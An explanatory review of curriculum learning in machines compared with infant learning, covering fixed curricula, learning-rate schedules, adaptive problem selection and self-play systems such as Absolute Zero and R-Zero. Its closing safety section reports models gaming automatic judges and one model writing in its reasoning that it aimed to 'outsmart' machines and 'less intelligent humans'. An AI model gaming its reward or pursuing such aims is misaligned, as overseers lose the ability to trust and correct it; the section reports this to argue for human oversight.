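A toddler with a new toy shows how the parts would work together. System A predicts what the toy will do, which reduces the number of actions worth trying. System B turns the toy over, which gives System A a better view of it. System M detects when the toddler has little left to learn from the toy, or when it would be better to watch somebody else play with it. System M could also replay memories in random order, so the learner would shuffle its own data.

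To set up System M, Dupoux and colleagues suggest a process like evolution. In an inner loop, Systems A and B learn during a simulated lifetime while System M stays fixed. In an outer loop, an algorithm changes the starting design and keeps the changes that lead to better lifetimes. Each lifetime is only one data point for the outer loop, so the process could need millions of lifetimes. The proposal is only a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners with a broad range of abilities are probably decades away.

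### Learning after release

Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*". Whether that is fair in late 2026 depends on what counts as learning.

The claim is too strong if it means any lasting use of new information within a task. In-context learning changes a language model's answers immediately, but the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

External memory makes the information last longer. A system can save notes or documents and put the relevant ones into a later prompt. This resembles replay, except that the stored material guides the next answer instead of training the network. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, because adding a note does not change the weights. But the system has to find the right note each time, and a model that handles a kind of problem badly may keep doing so even when the prompt includes a description of the problem.

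Updating a model's weights after release comes closest to what Dupoux and colleagues want. They cite research on language models, speech recognition and robots that adapt during use, but regard these methods as small changes to a rigid system. Developers still make most lasting improvements to general-purpose models by training and releasing a new version.

An AI system ran the research behind a leading BabyLM entry in 2026, which showed that the engineers no longer have to be human. This weakens the claim that learning depends on human experts, but the system that designs the training is still separate from the model being trained.

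Freezing a model's weights also allows developers to test it before release and expect the weights to stay the same afterward, which they couldn't do with an infant-like learner. Dupoux and colleagues accept that a system with more freedom to choose what it learns would be harder to keep to its intended goals, and they suggest people should be able to inspect and restrict System M.

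## When does a training order fixed in advance help a machine?

An easy-to-hard order helps a network mainly when training is short, when many labels are wrong, or when a hard task has parts that the network can learn separately. It makes almost no difference to image classifiers trained on clean data many times over. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once, and developers often leave the best text until the end. How well this works depends on how they change the learning rate during training.

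### Squares before rectangles

Much modern research on fixed curricula builds on an experiment with simple shapes. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) trained networks to sort small grey pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Some networks trained on the full range of shapes throughout. Others started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range. Training lasted up to 256 passes, and the networks that spent the first 128 on the easy shapes made the fewest errors on new pictures.

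The researchers had also trained those networks on more pictures, 10,000 easy ones as well as 10,000 harder ones. They therefore trained other networks on both collections together. These still did significantly worse than the networks with the best curriculum, so the extra pictures do not explain all of the advantage.

A small language model gained less from a similar approach. On its first pass through Wikipedia, it trained only on five-word stretches using only the 5,000 most common words. Each later pass added another 5,000 words, up to 20,000. In testing, the average logarithm of the rank the model gave the correct next word was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the typical rank improved from about 17th to 16th.

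Bengio and colleagues suggested that a curriculum works like a continuation method, a technique for minimising a complicated function. A network's loss can have many low points, and gradient descent may settle in a poor one. A continuation method starts with a smoothed version of the loss, which has fewer poor low points. It then changes this version into the real loss in small steps, moving the weights to the nearest low point after each step. In a curriculum, the easy examples might provide the smoothing.

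They also offered the simpler explanation that a beginner wastes less time on confusing examples. One test changed which examples a simple classifier trained on, but not their order. The classifier's error rate was 17.1% after ordinary training and 16.3% after training only on examples that fell on the correct side of the ideal boundary.

### A test with 25,000 networks

Bengio and colleagues chose the pace of their curricula arbitrarily, so a different pace might have worked better or worse. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tried many. They described a curriculum by a difficulty score for each example, a pacing function that sets how many examples are available at each step, and an order, such as easiest first. One of their pacing functions rises in a straight line:

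g(t) = N[b + (1 − b)t ÷ (aT)],

until it reaches N, the total number of examples. T is the length of training, b is the share of examples available at the start, and a is the share of training after which all of them are available. With 1,000 examples, b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, the network starts with the 200 easiest. It has 600 after 40% of training and all 1,000 after 80%.

The researchers scored each picture's difficulty by how consistently networks classify it correctly when it is missing from their training data. Other difficulty scores ranked the pictures similarly. Networks trained on shuffled pictures tended to learn them in a similar order, so ordinary training already contains a kind of curriculum.

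Wu and colleagues combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easiest first, hardest first and random. The random order also used a growing set of pictures, which isolated the effect of the growth. On two standard collections of small photographs, many of these schedules beat the average result of ordinary training. But some of so many schedules would do well by luck, so the researchers ran ordinary training 540 times to give it an equal chance of a lucky result. With this correction, no schedule was significantly better than ordinary training, and the three orders did about equally well.

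Easy-first training did help when the researchers cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 (about five passes through the data) or 352 (about one), and it helped more with less training. At 352 steps, even a random order with a growing set of pictures beat ordinary training, so part of the benefit came from training on fewer pictures.

Easy-first training also won by a wide margin when the researchers scrambled between 20% and 80% of the labels. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules left the wrongly labelled pictures out of training entirely. The difficulty score had identified bad data, and the network did better without it. Although the method looks like a test of order, this benefit came from the choice of training data.

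The same pattern appeared in larger collections of food photographs. Wu and colleagues warn against applying their results to very different tasks because they tested only image classification.

### Why easy examples can speed up learning

A mathematical model helps explain why order matters more in short training. In *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) studied a "student" network that learns to match the labels given by a fixed "teacher" network. The teacher uses only some of the inputs, half of them in the main analysis, so the student has to learn which inputs matter as well as how to use them.

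In easy examples, the irrelevant inputs are all zero. In hard ones, they vary as much as the relevant inputs. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so easy examples teach the student about the relevant inputs without adding accidental links to the irrelevant ones. The student's accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arcsin[R ÷ √(T(Qᵣ + ΔQᵢ))].

Here R measures how well the student's relevant weights match the teacher's, T is the size of the teacher's weights, and Qᵣ and Qᵢ are the sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights. Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs, which is 0 in easy examples and 1 in hard ones.

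Suppose T and Qᵣ are both 1 and R is 0.9. A student with no irrelevant weights (Qᵢ = 0) gets 85.6% of both easy and hard examples right. A student with Qᵢ = 1 does equally well on easy examples but gets only 72.0% of the hard ones right.

When the student saw each example once and the researchers tuned the settings for each order, easy-first training was usually best. It mainly sped up learning and improved final accuracy only modestly. Hard-first training could work better when the student's starting weights were large, and in some conditions both orders beat shuffling. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that these differences in settings may explain why earlier researchers recommended opposite orders.

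### What remains after long training?

The advantage disappears in this model if the student trains on each set of examples until its loss stops falling. The loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so the student ends at the lowest point for the last set of examples wherever it started.

For example, suppose the easy phase leaves a weight at 2, and the loss in the hard phase is ½(w − 1)². The weight then moves to 1, as it would have done without the easy phase. To preserve what the student learned earlier, Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the earlier weights, w₁:

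new loss = L₂(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w₁‖²,

where L₂ is the loss on the hard examples and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, the weight in the example settles at 1.5, halfway between the two solutions.

With this penalty, a curriculum could produce a lasting gain over training on all the examples together. The gain was largest when few inputs were relevant. When more than half were relevant, splitting the data into phases could do harm, because each phase contained less information than the full dataset.

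The loss of a deep network is not convex, so early training can have a permanent effect, as it did in the networks that trained too long on blurred images. That effect may not be useful, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it usually makes little difference for ordinary photographs.

Saglietti and colleagues also tested the model's prediction about irrelevant inputs on real photographs. They trained a network to identify the left of two side-by-side photographs while gradually raising the contrast of the right one. With the penalty in place, this order improved accuracy, especially when easy examples made up much of the data. They compare this with how toddlers remove clutter from their view by holding an object up close. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, adults learning to sort cartoon creatures benefited from a curriculum when 75% of the creatures' features were irrelevant, but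 not when every feature mattered.

### Learning a task in parts

Animal trainers often teach the parts of a complex task before the whole, a method called shaping, and some animals never learn the task without it. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) models a case where training order can make a similarly large difference.

Their learner makes a series of yes-or-no choices and receives a reward only if all of them are correct. With eight choices, random guessing succeeds on average once in 256 attempts, so a beginner gets very little feedback. The full task combines several simpler ones, and the learner has to work out how to do each one and how much weight to give it.

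For two parts, the model gives approximate learning times. If τ is the time needed to learn one part alone, learning both parts first takes 2τ, plus a usually shorter period to learn how to combine them. Learning the full task directly takes about

τ ÷ [(v₁v₁*)² + (v₂v₂*)²],

where v₁ and v₂ are the weights the learner gives the parts at the start, and v₁* and v₂* are the correct ones. If the learner starts with the correct, equal weights, each product is 0.5 and direct learning also takes 2τ, so the curriculum saves no time. If each product is only 0.125, direct learning takes 32τ. The value of τ itself grows roughly exponentially with the number of choices, so the delay can become enormous.

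Learning the parts first also made the learner less sensitive to noise in the updates to the parts' weights. In some simulations, the learner mastered the full task only with the curriculum.

The comparison changes more than the order of training, because the curriculum also gives the learner separate rewards for each part, which direct training never does. The model also assumes that the trainer knows the parts and that the learner uses a separate network for each one. Even so, the comparison suggests why curricula may matter more in reinforcement learning than in image classification, where the learner gets useful feedback from every labelled picture, even at the start.

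### Problems just above a model's level

Inamdar and colleagues used a series of models to build a curriculum made up only of what they call transitional problems. A problem qualifies if every model below a certain level fails it and every model at or above that level solves it. This rule excludes any problem that a weak model solves but a stronger one fails, which removes many problems that a weak model solved by luck.

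For chess, the researchers used Maia-2, a model that imitates human players of different strengths. They trained its weakest setting on problems from successive levels. Compared with ordinary shuffled training, the level-up order improved results by 9.9% on positions from games and by 6.0% on puzzles. Sorting positions by the number of legal moves lowered results by 7.3%. A model trained on game positions in level-up order solved 35.5% of a separate set of puzzles, more than models trained in any of the other orders.

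The experiment separates the effect of order from the effect of selection better than many others do. With the same transitional problems, level-up order beat random order, which beat level-down order, so the difference must come from order. In the puzzle experiment, all three orders also beat ordinary training on a general sample of puzzles, so choosing transitional problems helped too.

The researchers found a similar ranking when they trained small language models on school mathematics problems. The margin varied, and in one test a model with 0.5 billion parameters only matched ordinary training on the full collection. All the runs were short, with about 10 to 15 updates in the main mathematics tests and at most 180 in chess, so the gains fit Wu and colleagues' finding that order helps when training time is limited. The method also needs stronger models, or later versions of the same model,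 to sort the problems first.

### Sorting text for large language models

Pretraining resembles the short runs in these experiments in that a large model usually sees each text only once. Ordering by difficulty has worked better here than in the BabyLM Challenge. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026) reports that models trained on easy text first needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to match the performance of ordinary training. Starting with easy-first order as a warm-up and then switching to random order gave lasting gains of up to 3.5%.

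The researchers tested six measures of difficulty, chosen from 15 because they overlapped little. The most useful were readability, variety of vocabulary, and how much a computer could compress the text, which reflects how repetitive it is. The 3.5% figure is the best of many results, so a typical gain would be smaller.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula that sorted the same text samples by word frequency, by the age at which people learn the words, or by the variety of verbs. The models went through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order. The order mainly changed which texts they were trained on in each phase.

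Developers change the mixture of data more often than they sort individual texts. They start with broad web text, then add more mathematics, code and other carefully chosen material in a later stage called mid-training. This orders data by quality or subject, not necessarily by difficulty.

### How the learning rate can reverse the result

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining. Large early steps help a model move away from its random starting weights, and smaller steps later average out the noise from individual batches. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) lowered the rate to zero for a model with 610 million parameters. It reached a lower loss than a model trained on two and a half times as much text with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak.

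But a falling learning rate also means the model learns least from the text it sees last. Suppose one weight matters only for mathematics, and each batch of mathematical text removes a share of that weight's error equal to the learning rate. Two of the ten training steps use mathematical text. The table shows how much of the original error remains.

| Learning rate | Mathematics in first two steps | Mathematics in last two steps |
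|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.855 |
| Stays at 0.275 | 0.526 | 0.526 |

When the learning rate falls during training, saving the mathematics for the end wastes most of it. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why sorting text from low to high quality had brought little benefit in earlier studies. They tried lowering the rate more gently, and also tried keeping it from falling and averaging the weights of several saved copies of the model instead. With these changes, ordering by quality improved benchmark scores by 1.64% over shuffling, in models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

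The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from a developer's own tests. The tests compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra high-quality data in the last 10% of training. One schedule lowered the rate smoothly throughout, and the other held it steady until the last 10%. Without the extra data, the two schedules produced similar final scores. Adding the data gave the highest score, 38.10, with the steady schedule, but slightly lowered the score with the smooth one. The researchers suspect that the smooth schedule had made the learning rate too low for the model to adapt to the new data mixture.

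The most direct test of this interaction is *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 training runs. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical. For each proportion, the researchers varied only the timing of the mathematics.

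When the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model did better on new mathematical text if the mathematics started earlier, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, the model did better if all the mathematics came at the end. A larger model of a different design showed the same reversal. Someone who tested only one learning-rate schedule could therefore have found either order better, depending on the schedule.

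Noise explains why putting the mathematics last worked best under a constant learning rate. Every update adds some random error, and only mathematical text can correct the weights that matter just for mathematics. At a constant rate, as the table shows, this text removes the same amount of the original error wherever it is placed, but putting it last also corrects the noise from all the earlier steps. When the rate falls, the best order in the paper's mathematical model can have three stages: web text, then a mixture with a growing share of mathematics, then mathematics alone.

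The researchers also varied when the learning rate began to fall. In all 19 sets of runs, the best results came from keeping it high when mathematical text was added and lowering it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period that included mathematics. They judged results mainly by the loss on mathematical text, so a different schedule might be best for a model's other abilities.

Developers who want to use good data late in training may get better results by placing it before the very end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a series of models trained with the same high-quality data, each in a different tenth of training. The best position was where the finished model had the lowest loss on the data it had seen at that point. When the learning rate dropped in sudden steps, this could be well before the end. The researchers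 could predict the position in advance from the training settings, so developers would not have to test every position.

The best schedule may also depend on what happens after pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after further training on example answers if their learning rate had not fallen during pretraining. The data order that looks best at the end of pretraining may therefore not produce the best finished model.

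## What happens when a machine's tasks adapt to its ability?

Matching tasks to a machine's current ability often speeds up learning, and in simulated worlds it has also improved performance on unseen tasks. Language models learn little from problems they always or never solve, so choosing problems by success rate can make reinforcement learning more efficient. Some models now write their own problems and improve for a few rounds, but their problems tend to become repetitive and their answers less reliable. Leading laboratories still appear to rely mostly on material they collect beforehand.

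### A teacher that knows the learner's weights

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied programs that choose training examples one at a time for another program. Their "omniscient teacher" has access to the learner's current weights w, its learning rate η, and the weights w* that it should end up with. The learner uses ordinary gradient descent, so an example whose loss has slope g moves its weights to w − ηg. The squared distance from the target is then

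‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩.

The teacher cannot change the first term on the right, which is the distance before the update. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the example's difficulty, because examples that the learner gets badly wrong tend to have steep slopes. They call ⟨w − w*, g⟩ its usefulness. This term multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and it is large when the update points towards the target. The teacher picks the example with the lowest value of

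η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness.

Suppose a single weight is at 0 and should be at 1. An easy example has a slope of −1, so its difficulty and usefulness are both 1. A hard example has a slope of −4, so its difficulty is 16 and its usefulness is 4.

| Learning rate | Squared distance after the easy example | Squared distance after the hard example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

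With the higher learning rate, the hard example pushes the weight to 2, which is as far from the target as it started. With the lower rate, the hard example moves the weight to 0.4, while the easy one moves it only to 0.1. Easy examples are therefore safer when steps are large, and hard ones are better when steps are small. The steps usually shrink as a learner approaches its target, even at a constant learning rate, so the rule tends to produce an easy-to-hard order without anyone specifying one. When the teacher chose handwritten digits for a learner, it started with easy ones and gradually moved to harder ones.

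Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this teacher is never slower than random selection. If the teacher can also construct any example it needs, the learner takes about the same number of examples each time it halves its remaining error. In experiments with simple artificial data, the teacher's sequence worked better than the same examples in random order, so its advantage did not come from selection alone.

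The main limitation is that the teacher has to know w*, so somebody must already have solved the task. This is realistic when engineers want to copy a large trained model into a smaller one, but not when they want a model to learn something new. Liu and colleagues also tested teachers with less information. A teacher that could observe only the learner's outputs helped in most cases but did poorly in some.

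The gain also does not show that a teacher has to watch the learner, because Chen and colleagues found no benefit from watching learners that were equally predictable.

### Did the teacher choose like an infant?

Liu and colleagues compared the teacher's choices with recordings of four one-year-olds playing with toys. Each child wore a head camera for about ten and a half minutes. The researchers cropped each frame to the toy the child was attending to, which gave them about 4,000 pictures of ten toys. A network pretrained on ImageNet converted the pictures into lists of numbers, and the teacher selected examples for a simple classifier for naming the toys.

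The teacher tended to choose many pictures of one toy in a row before moving to another, similar to how the infants looked at one toy for a while and then switched. Random selection jumped between toys. The classifier learned faster from the teacher's choices than from random ones.

The resemblance is suggestive, but the researchers judged it by looking at the sequences and did not measure it. More than half of the pictures showed a toy frog, which makes long runs of one toy more likely in any order. The speed test compared the teacher's order with random order, so it does not show that the infants' order would have worked as well. The teacher could safely repeat a toy because it checked every choice against the target weights, but an ordinary network that trains on one toy at a time risks catastrophic forgetting.

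### Early automatic curricula

Reinforcement learning researchers usually lack a target set of weights, so they have looked for signs that a task is worth practising. Having a program play against itself is one of the oldest ways to keep tasks at the right level, because the opponent improves with the player. *SPADE* (2026) traces this method from the backgammon program TD-Gammon in 1995 to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without human games.

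Another approach chooses tasks according to learning progress. In 2017, Alex Graves and colleagues used a network's recent improvement to decide which task it should practise next. In some cases this halved the training time, although choosing tasks at random also worked surprisingly well. The same year, Tambet Matiisen and colleagues tested a similar rule that favoured tasks on which the learner's score was changing fastest, in either direction. A falling score is a sign of forgetting, so the rule also brought back tasks the learner had begun to forget. With this rule, a program learned to solve a Minecraft maze that it could not solve when trained on it directly. The experiments on both methods mainly measured how quickly the learner mastered the tasks it practised, not how well it handled new kinds of task.

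Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had one program set tasks for another by carrying them out first. The second program then had to repeat or undo what the first had done, which guaranteed that every task was possible. The first program received a larger reward when the second took longer to complete the task.

### Generating whole environments

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adapts the environment. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and makes small random changes to the terrain, such as adding gaps and stumps. It keeps a new terrain only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it regularly tests whether a walker from one terrain does better on another than the walker already there.

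POET produced walkers that could cross terrain on which direct training failed. A curriculum that moved gradually towards the same terrain usually failed too, which suggests that it was difficult to predict which intermediate terrains would help. But each walker specialised in its own terrain, so the experiment provides little evidence about how walkers would perform on unseen terrain.

In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues addressed this with PAIRED, which trains three programs together. One designs mazes, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer's reward is an estimate of regret:

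regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

Suppose solving a maze scores 1 and failing scores 0. An impossible maze gives a regret of 0 because the protagonist and antagonist both fail, and a trivial one gives 0 because both succeed. A maze that only the antagonist can solve gives a regret of 1. The designer is therefore rewarded for making mazes that are possible but still beyond the protagonist. If its reward depended only on the protagonist's failure, it could earn that reward by walling off the exit.

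PAIRED adapted the layout of the mazes, and its protagonists solved some complicated new mazes that programs trained on random or purely adversarial designs could not. However, the designer's credit for a maze depends on the antagonist, so it gets none when the protagonist and antagonist both fail, even if a better program could solve the maze.

DeepMind extended the idea to many kinds of game in XLand, a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds. In 2021, it trained agents on hundreds of thousands of generated games, such as finding objects or keeping them away from an opponent, and continually adjusted the rules for selecting tasks to keep the difficulty suitable. The agents then earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including unfamiliar games such as hide-and-seek. A 2023 successor could improve at new tasks within a few attempts. In that study, training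 on tasks near the edge of the agent's ability worked better than training on tasks chosen uniformly at random, which is more direct evidence that adaptation helped.

Some methods inspired by toddlers are not adaptive. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents few rewards at first and more frequent ones later, but set the timing of the change in advance.

### Why language models need both successes and failures

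Reinforcement learning for language models often uses problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that kind of answer, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the model gets one attempt out of eight right, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed attempt has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight attempts have the same result, whether success or failure, the algorithm sets every advantage to 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

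If the model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure in eight attempts is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed outcome |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |

As a model improves, a problem can move down this table from nearly useless to very useful and back to nearly useless. A set of problems that suits the model early in training will suit it less well later. The table shows only how often the model gets some signal, not how much it learns from that signal. Still, it explains why so many methods aim for a success rate of about 50%, and why infants' apparent preference for intermediate surprise interests machine learning researchers.

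### Skipping problems that teach nothing

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that uses this fact. The model had 32 billion parameters and made 16 attempts at each problem. A technique called dynamic sampling discarded every problem the model solved on all 16 attempts or on none, then kept drawing new ones until the batch was full.

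The researchers added dynamic sampling after several other improvements, and it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Generating the discarded attempts takes extra computing, but the researchers report that total training time hardly changed because the model needed fewer updates. This is one of the closest comparisons with ordinary sampling at similar training time, although the gain was measured in only one sequence of improvements.

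Dynamic sampling adapts which problems the model learns from, but the problems all came from a fixed set of 17,000 that the researchers had collected and edited.

Other researchers have had less success with dynamic sampling. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around the 75th step, and that it considerably increased the computation needed for each step.

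*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the method favours problems of medium difficulty, since hard ones usually produce only failures and drop out. It instead gives hard problems more attempts. At a success rate of 5%, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 raises the chance of getting both successes and failures from 34% to 81%. This keeps hard problems in training but uses more computation on each.

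Choosing problems adaptively also has theoretical support. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) shows that it can greatly reduce the number of worked solutions a model needs from a teacher.

### Adjusting the difficulty of a task

If software can generate tasks at different levels, it can also change the level during training. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the rule

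new difficulty = old difficulty + β(success rate − τ),

with limits that keep the result between 0 and a maximum. In one of its examples, β is 2, τ is 0.5 and the model makes eight attempts. Six successes raise the difficulty by 0.5, two successes lower it by 0.5, and four leave it unchanged.

A second rule temporarily retires an environment if the model has not succeeded in it for five steps, if its difficulty has not risen for ten steps, or if its difficulty has stayed at the maximum for five steps. The system therefore stops spending time on tasks the model currently cannot do or has already mastered.

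### Models that write their own problems

As a model improves, a fixed set of problems eventually has none left that are hard for it. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to propose programming tasks and to try to solve them, with a Python program checking the results. In each task, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

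The model earns one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing good ones. The proposer's reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, except that a task the solver never completes earns 0. A task the solver completes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one it always completes earns 0.

Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, this method raised the average score on code and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best model of similar size that had trained on problems selected by people. But the two had different starting points, and comparing models with the same starting point gives a less consistent result:

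| Starting model | Self-written tasks | Best comparison model trained on selected problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 for code, 7 billion | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Other teams had trained the comparison models with different methods and problems, so the comparison does not control for the amount of computing used. It does show that a model can come close to their results without any human-written problems in this stage of training, although the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

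Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's training mattered. When they rewarded the model only for solving tasks, its score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on learning to propose tasks of the right difficulty. However, the proposer still changed as the solver learned, because the two shared weights.

### Removing the checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without a program that checks answers. They made two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

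1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains only on those for which between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

The researchers compared this with a Solver that trained on questions from an untrained Challenger. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests.

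| Starting model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | Trained Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

This comes closer to isolating the benefit of adapting questions to the Solver. The trained Challenger helped all four models, but three of them gained less than two points, and training the Challenger took extra computing. The Qwen models also improved on tests outside mathematics.

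Human-written problems still worked slightly better than R-Zero's. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a labelled human collection gave higher scores than R-Zero on six of ten tests, with averages of 45.0 and 44.3. The best results in mathematics came from training with R-Zero first and then on human problems, which beat human problems alone by 2.35 points. Some of that gain may come from the additional training.

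### Why the improvement stops

R-Zero's gains did not last. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on the mathematics tests, measured slightly differently, rose to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

One likely reason is that the answers used for training got worse as the questions got harder. A Solver trained on wrong answers is rewarded for repeating its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and checked the answers against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. In an experiment with another model, *AERO* (2026) found that only 35% of majority answers were correct by the fifth round.

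Disagreement among the Solver's answers is also an unreliable sign that a question is worth learning from, because a badly worded question can split the answers as evenly as a difficult one. Random events cause the same problem for a learner that seeks surprise. R-Zero's filter removes questions with very little agreement, but an ambiguous question with two popular answers could still pass.

The questions can also lose variety. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's questions increasingly repeated those of earlier rounds, even as R-Zero's measure of repetition fell. That measure compared only the wording of questions within a single batch, but a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can need the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that question-writing models settle on a narrow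 set of templates early in training, and that standard measures of wording miss this.

### What the 2026 systems changed

R-Diverse translates each question into a short computer program and compares the programs, so two word problems with different stories but the same calculation count as similar. It also stores earlier questions, penalises new ones that resemble them, and replays some of the old ones to limit forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 50.7 in mathematics after three rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero, and rose to 52.6 after five. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.5 after five rounds, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero after three. Li and colleagues therefore delayed the decline, although five rounds are too few to show that they prevented it.

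Other systems bring in material from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human examples and trains the Solver on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. *INFUSER* (2026) bases its questions on documents, so the answers do not have to come from what the model has already learned. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), a system called DARC gets its answers from a copy of the student that can read the source document. These systems are less independent than R-Zero, but they are more likely to correct the model's errors.

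*CompassPlay* (2026) judges a question by what it is likely to teach the Solver instead of by how often the Solver gets it right. The system calculates how the question would change the Solver's weights, then compares this with the change that would improve the Solver's performance on a set of reference problems. The closer the two directions, the larger the question-writer's reward. This resembles the usefulness term in iterative machine teaching, with the reference problems used in place of the unknown target weights. The reference problems need correct answers, and in the coding experiments they are a fixed external set, so part of this adaptive system is still static.

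### Automatic checkers and safety

This research focuses mostly on programming and mathematics because software can often check the answers. Software can't check in the same way whether an essay is good or a conversation is helpful, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily extend to such tasks. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend it by training a judge alongside the Challenger and Solver. The judge learns from predefined pairs of better and worse answers, so some information about what counts as good still comes from outside the system.

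A model can learn to earn higher scores from a judge without doing better work. The design-task system guards against this by comparing the judge's scores with those of an expert or a second judge not used in training. If the first judge's scores rise while the others stay flat, the system withdraws the environment until a person has reviewed it.

While training the Llama model on tasks it generated itself, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw a different warning sign, disturbing passages in the model's reasoning. In one, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

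A few passages from one model do not show that it had a harmful goal, or that writing its own tasks caused the problem. Researchers could test the cause by training the same model on a fixed set of problems and comparing how often such passages appear. Self-written tasks make oversight harder in one respect, because people cannot inspect the whole training set before training begins.

### How static is training at leading laboratories?

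Leading laboratories disclose little about how they choose training tasks. Yu and colleagues complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had left out details needed to reproduce their results.

Pretraining data are still mostly static, but in reinforcement learning some developers adapt the choice of problems to the model's ability. In its 2025 report on the Kimi k1.5 model, the Chinese company Moonshot described choosing problems in proportion to the model's failure rate. A problem the model solves 20% of the time would come up four times as often as one it solves 80% of the time, but the developers had still assembled the set of problems before training.

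Absolute Zero and R-Zero go further, but they report results only for models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Laboratories may be using similar methods on larger models without saying so. In the published systems, people still choose the subject, the reward and the rule for adjusting difficulty, so the tasks adapt only within those limits.

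## Do infants' early limits explain how they learn from so little data?

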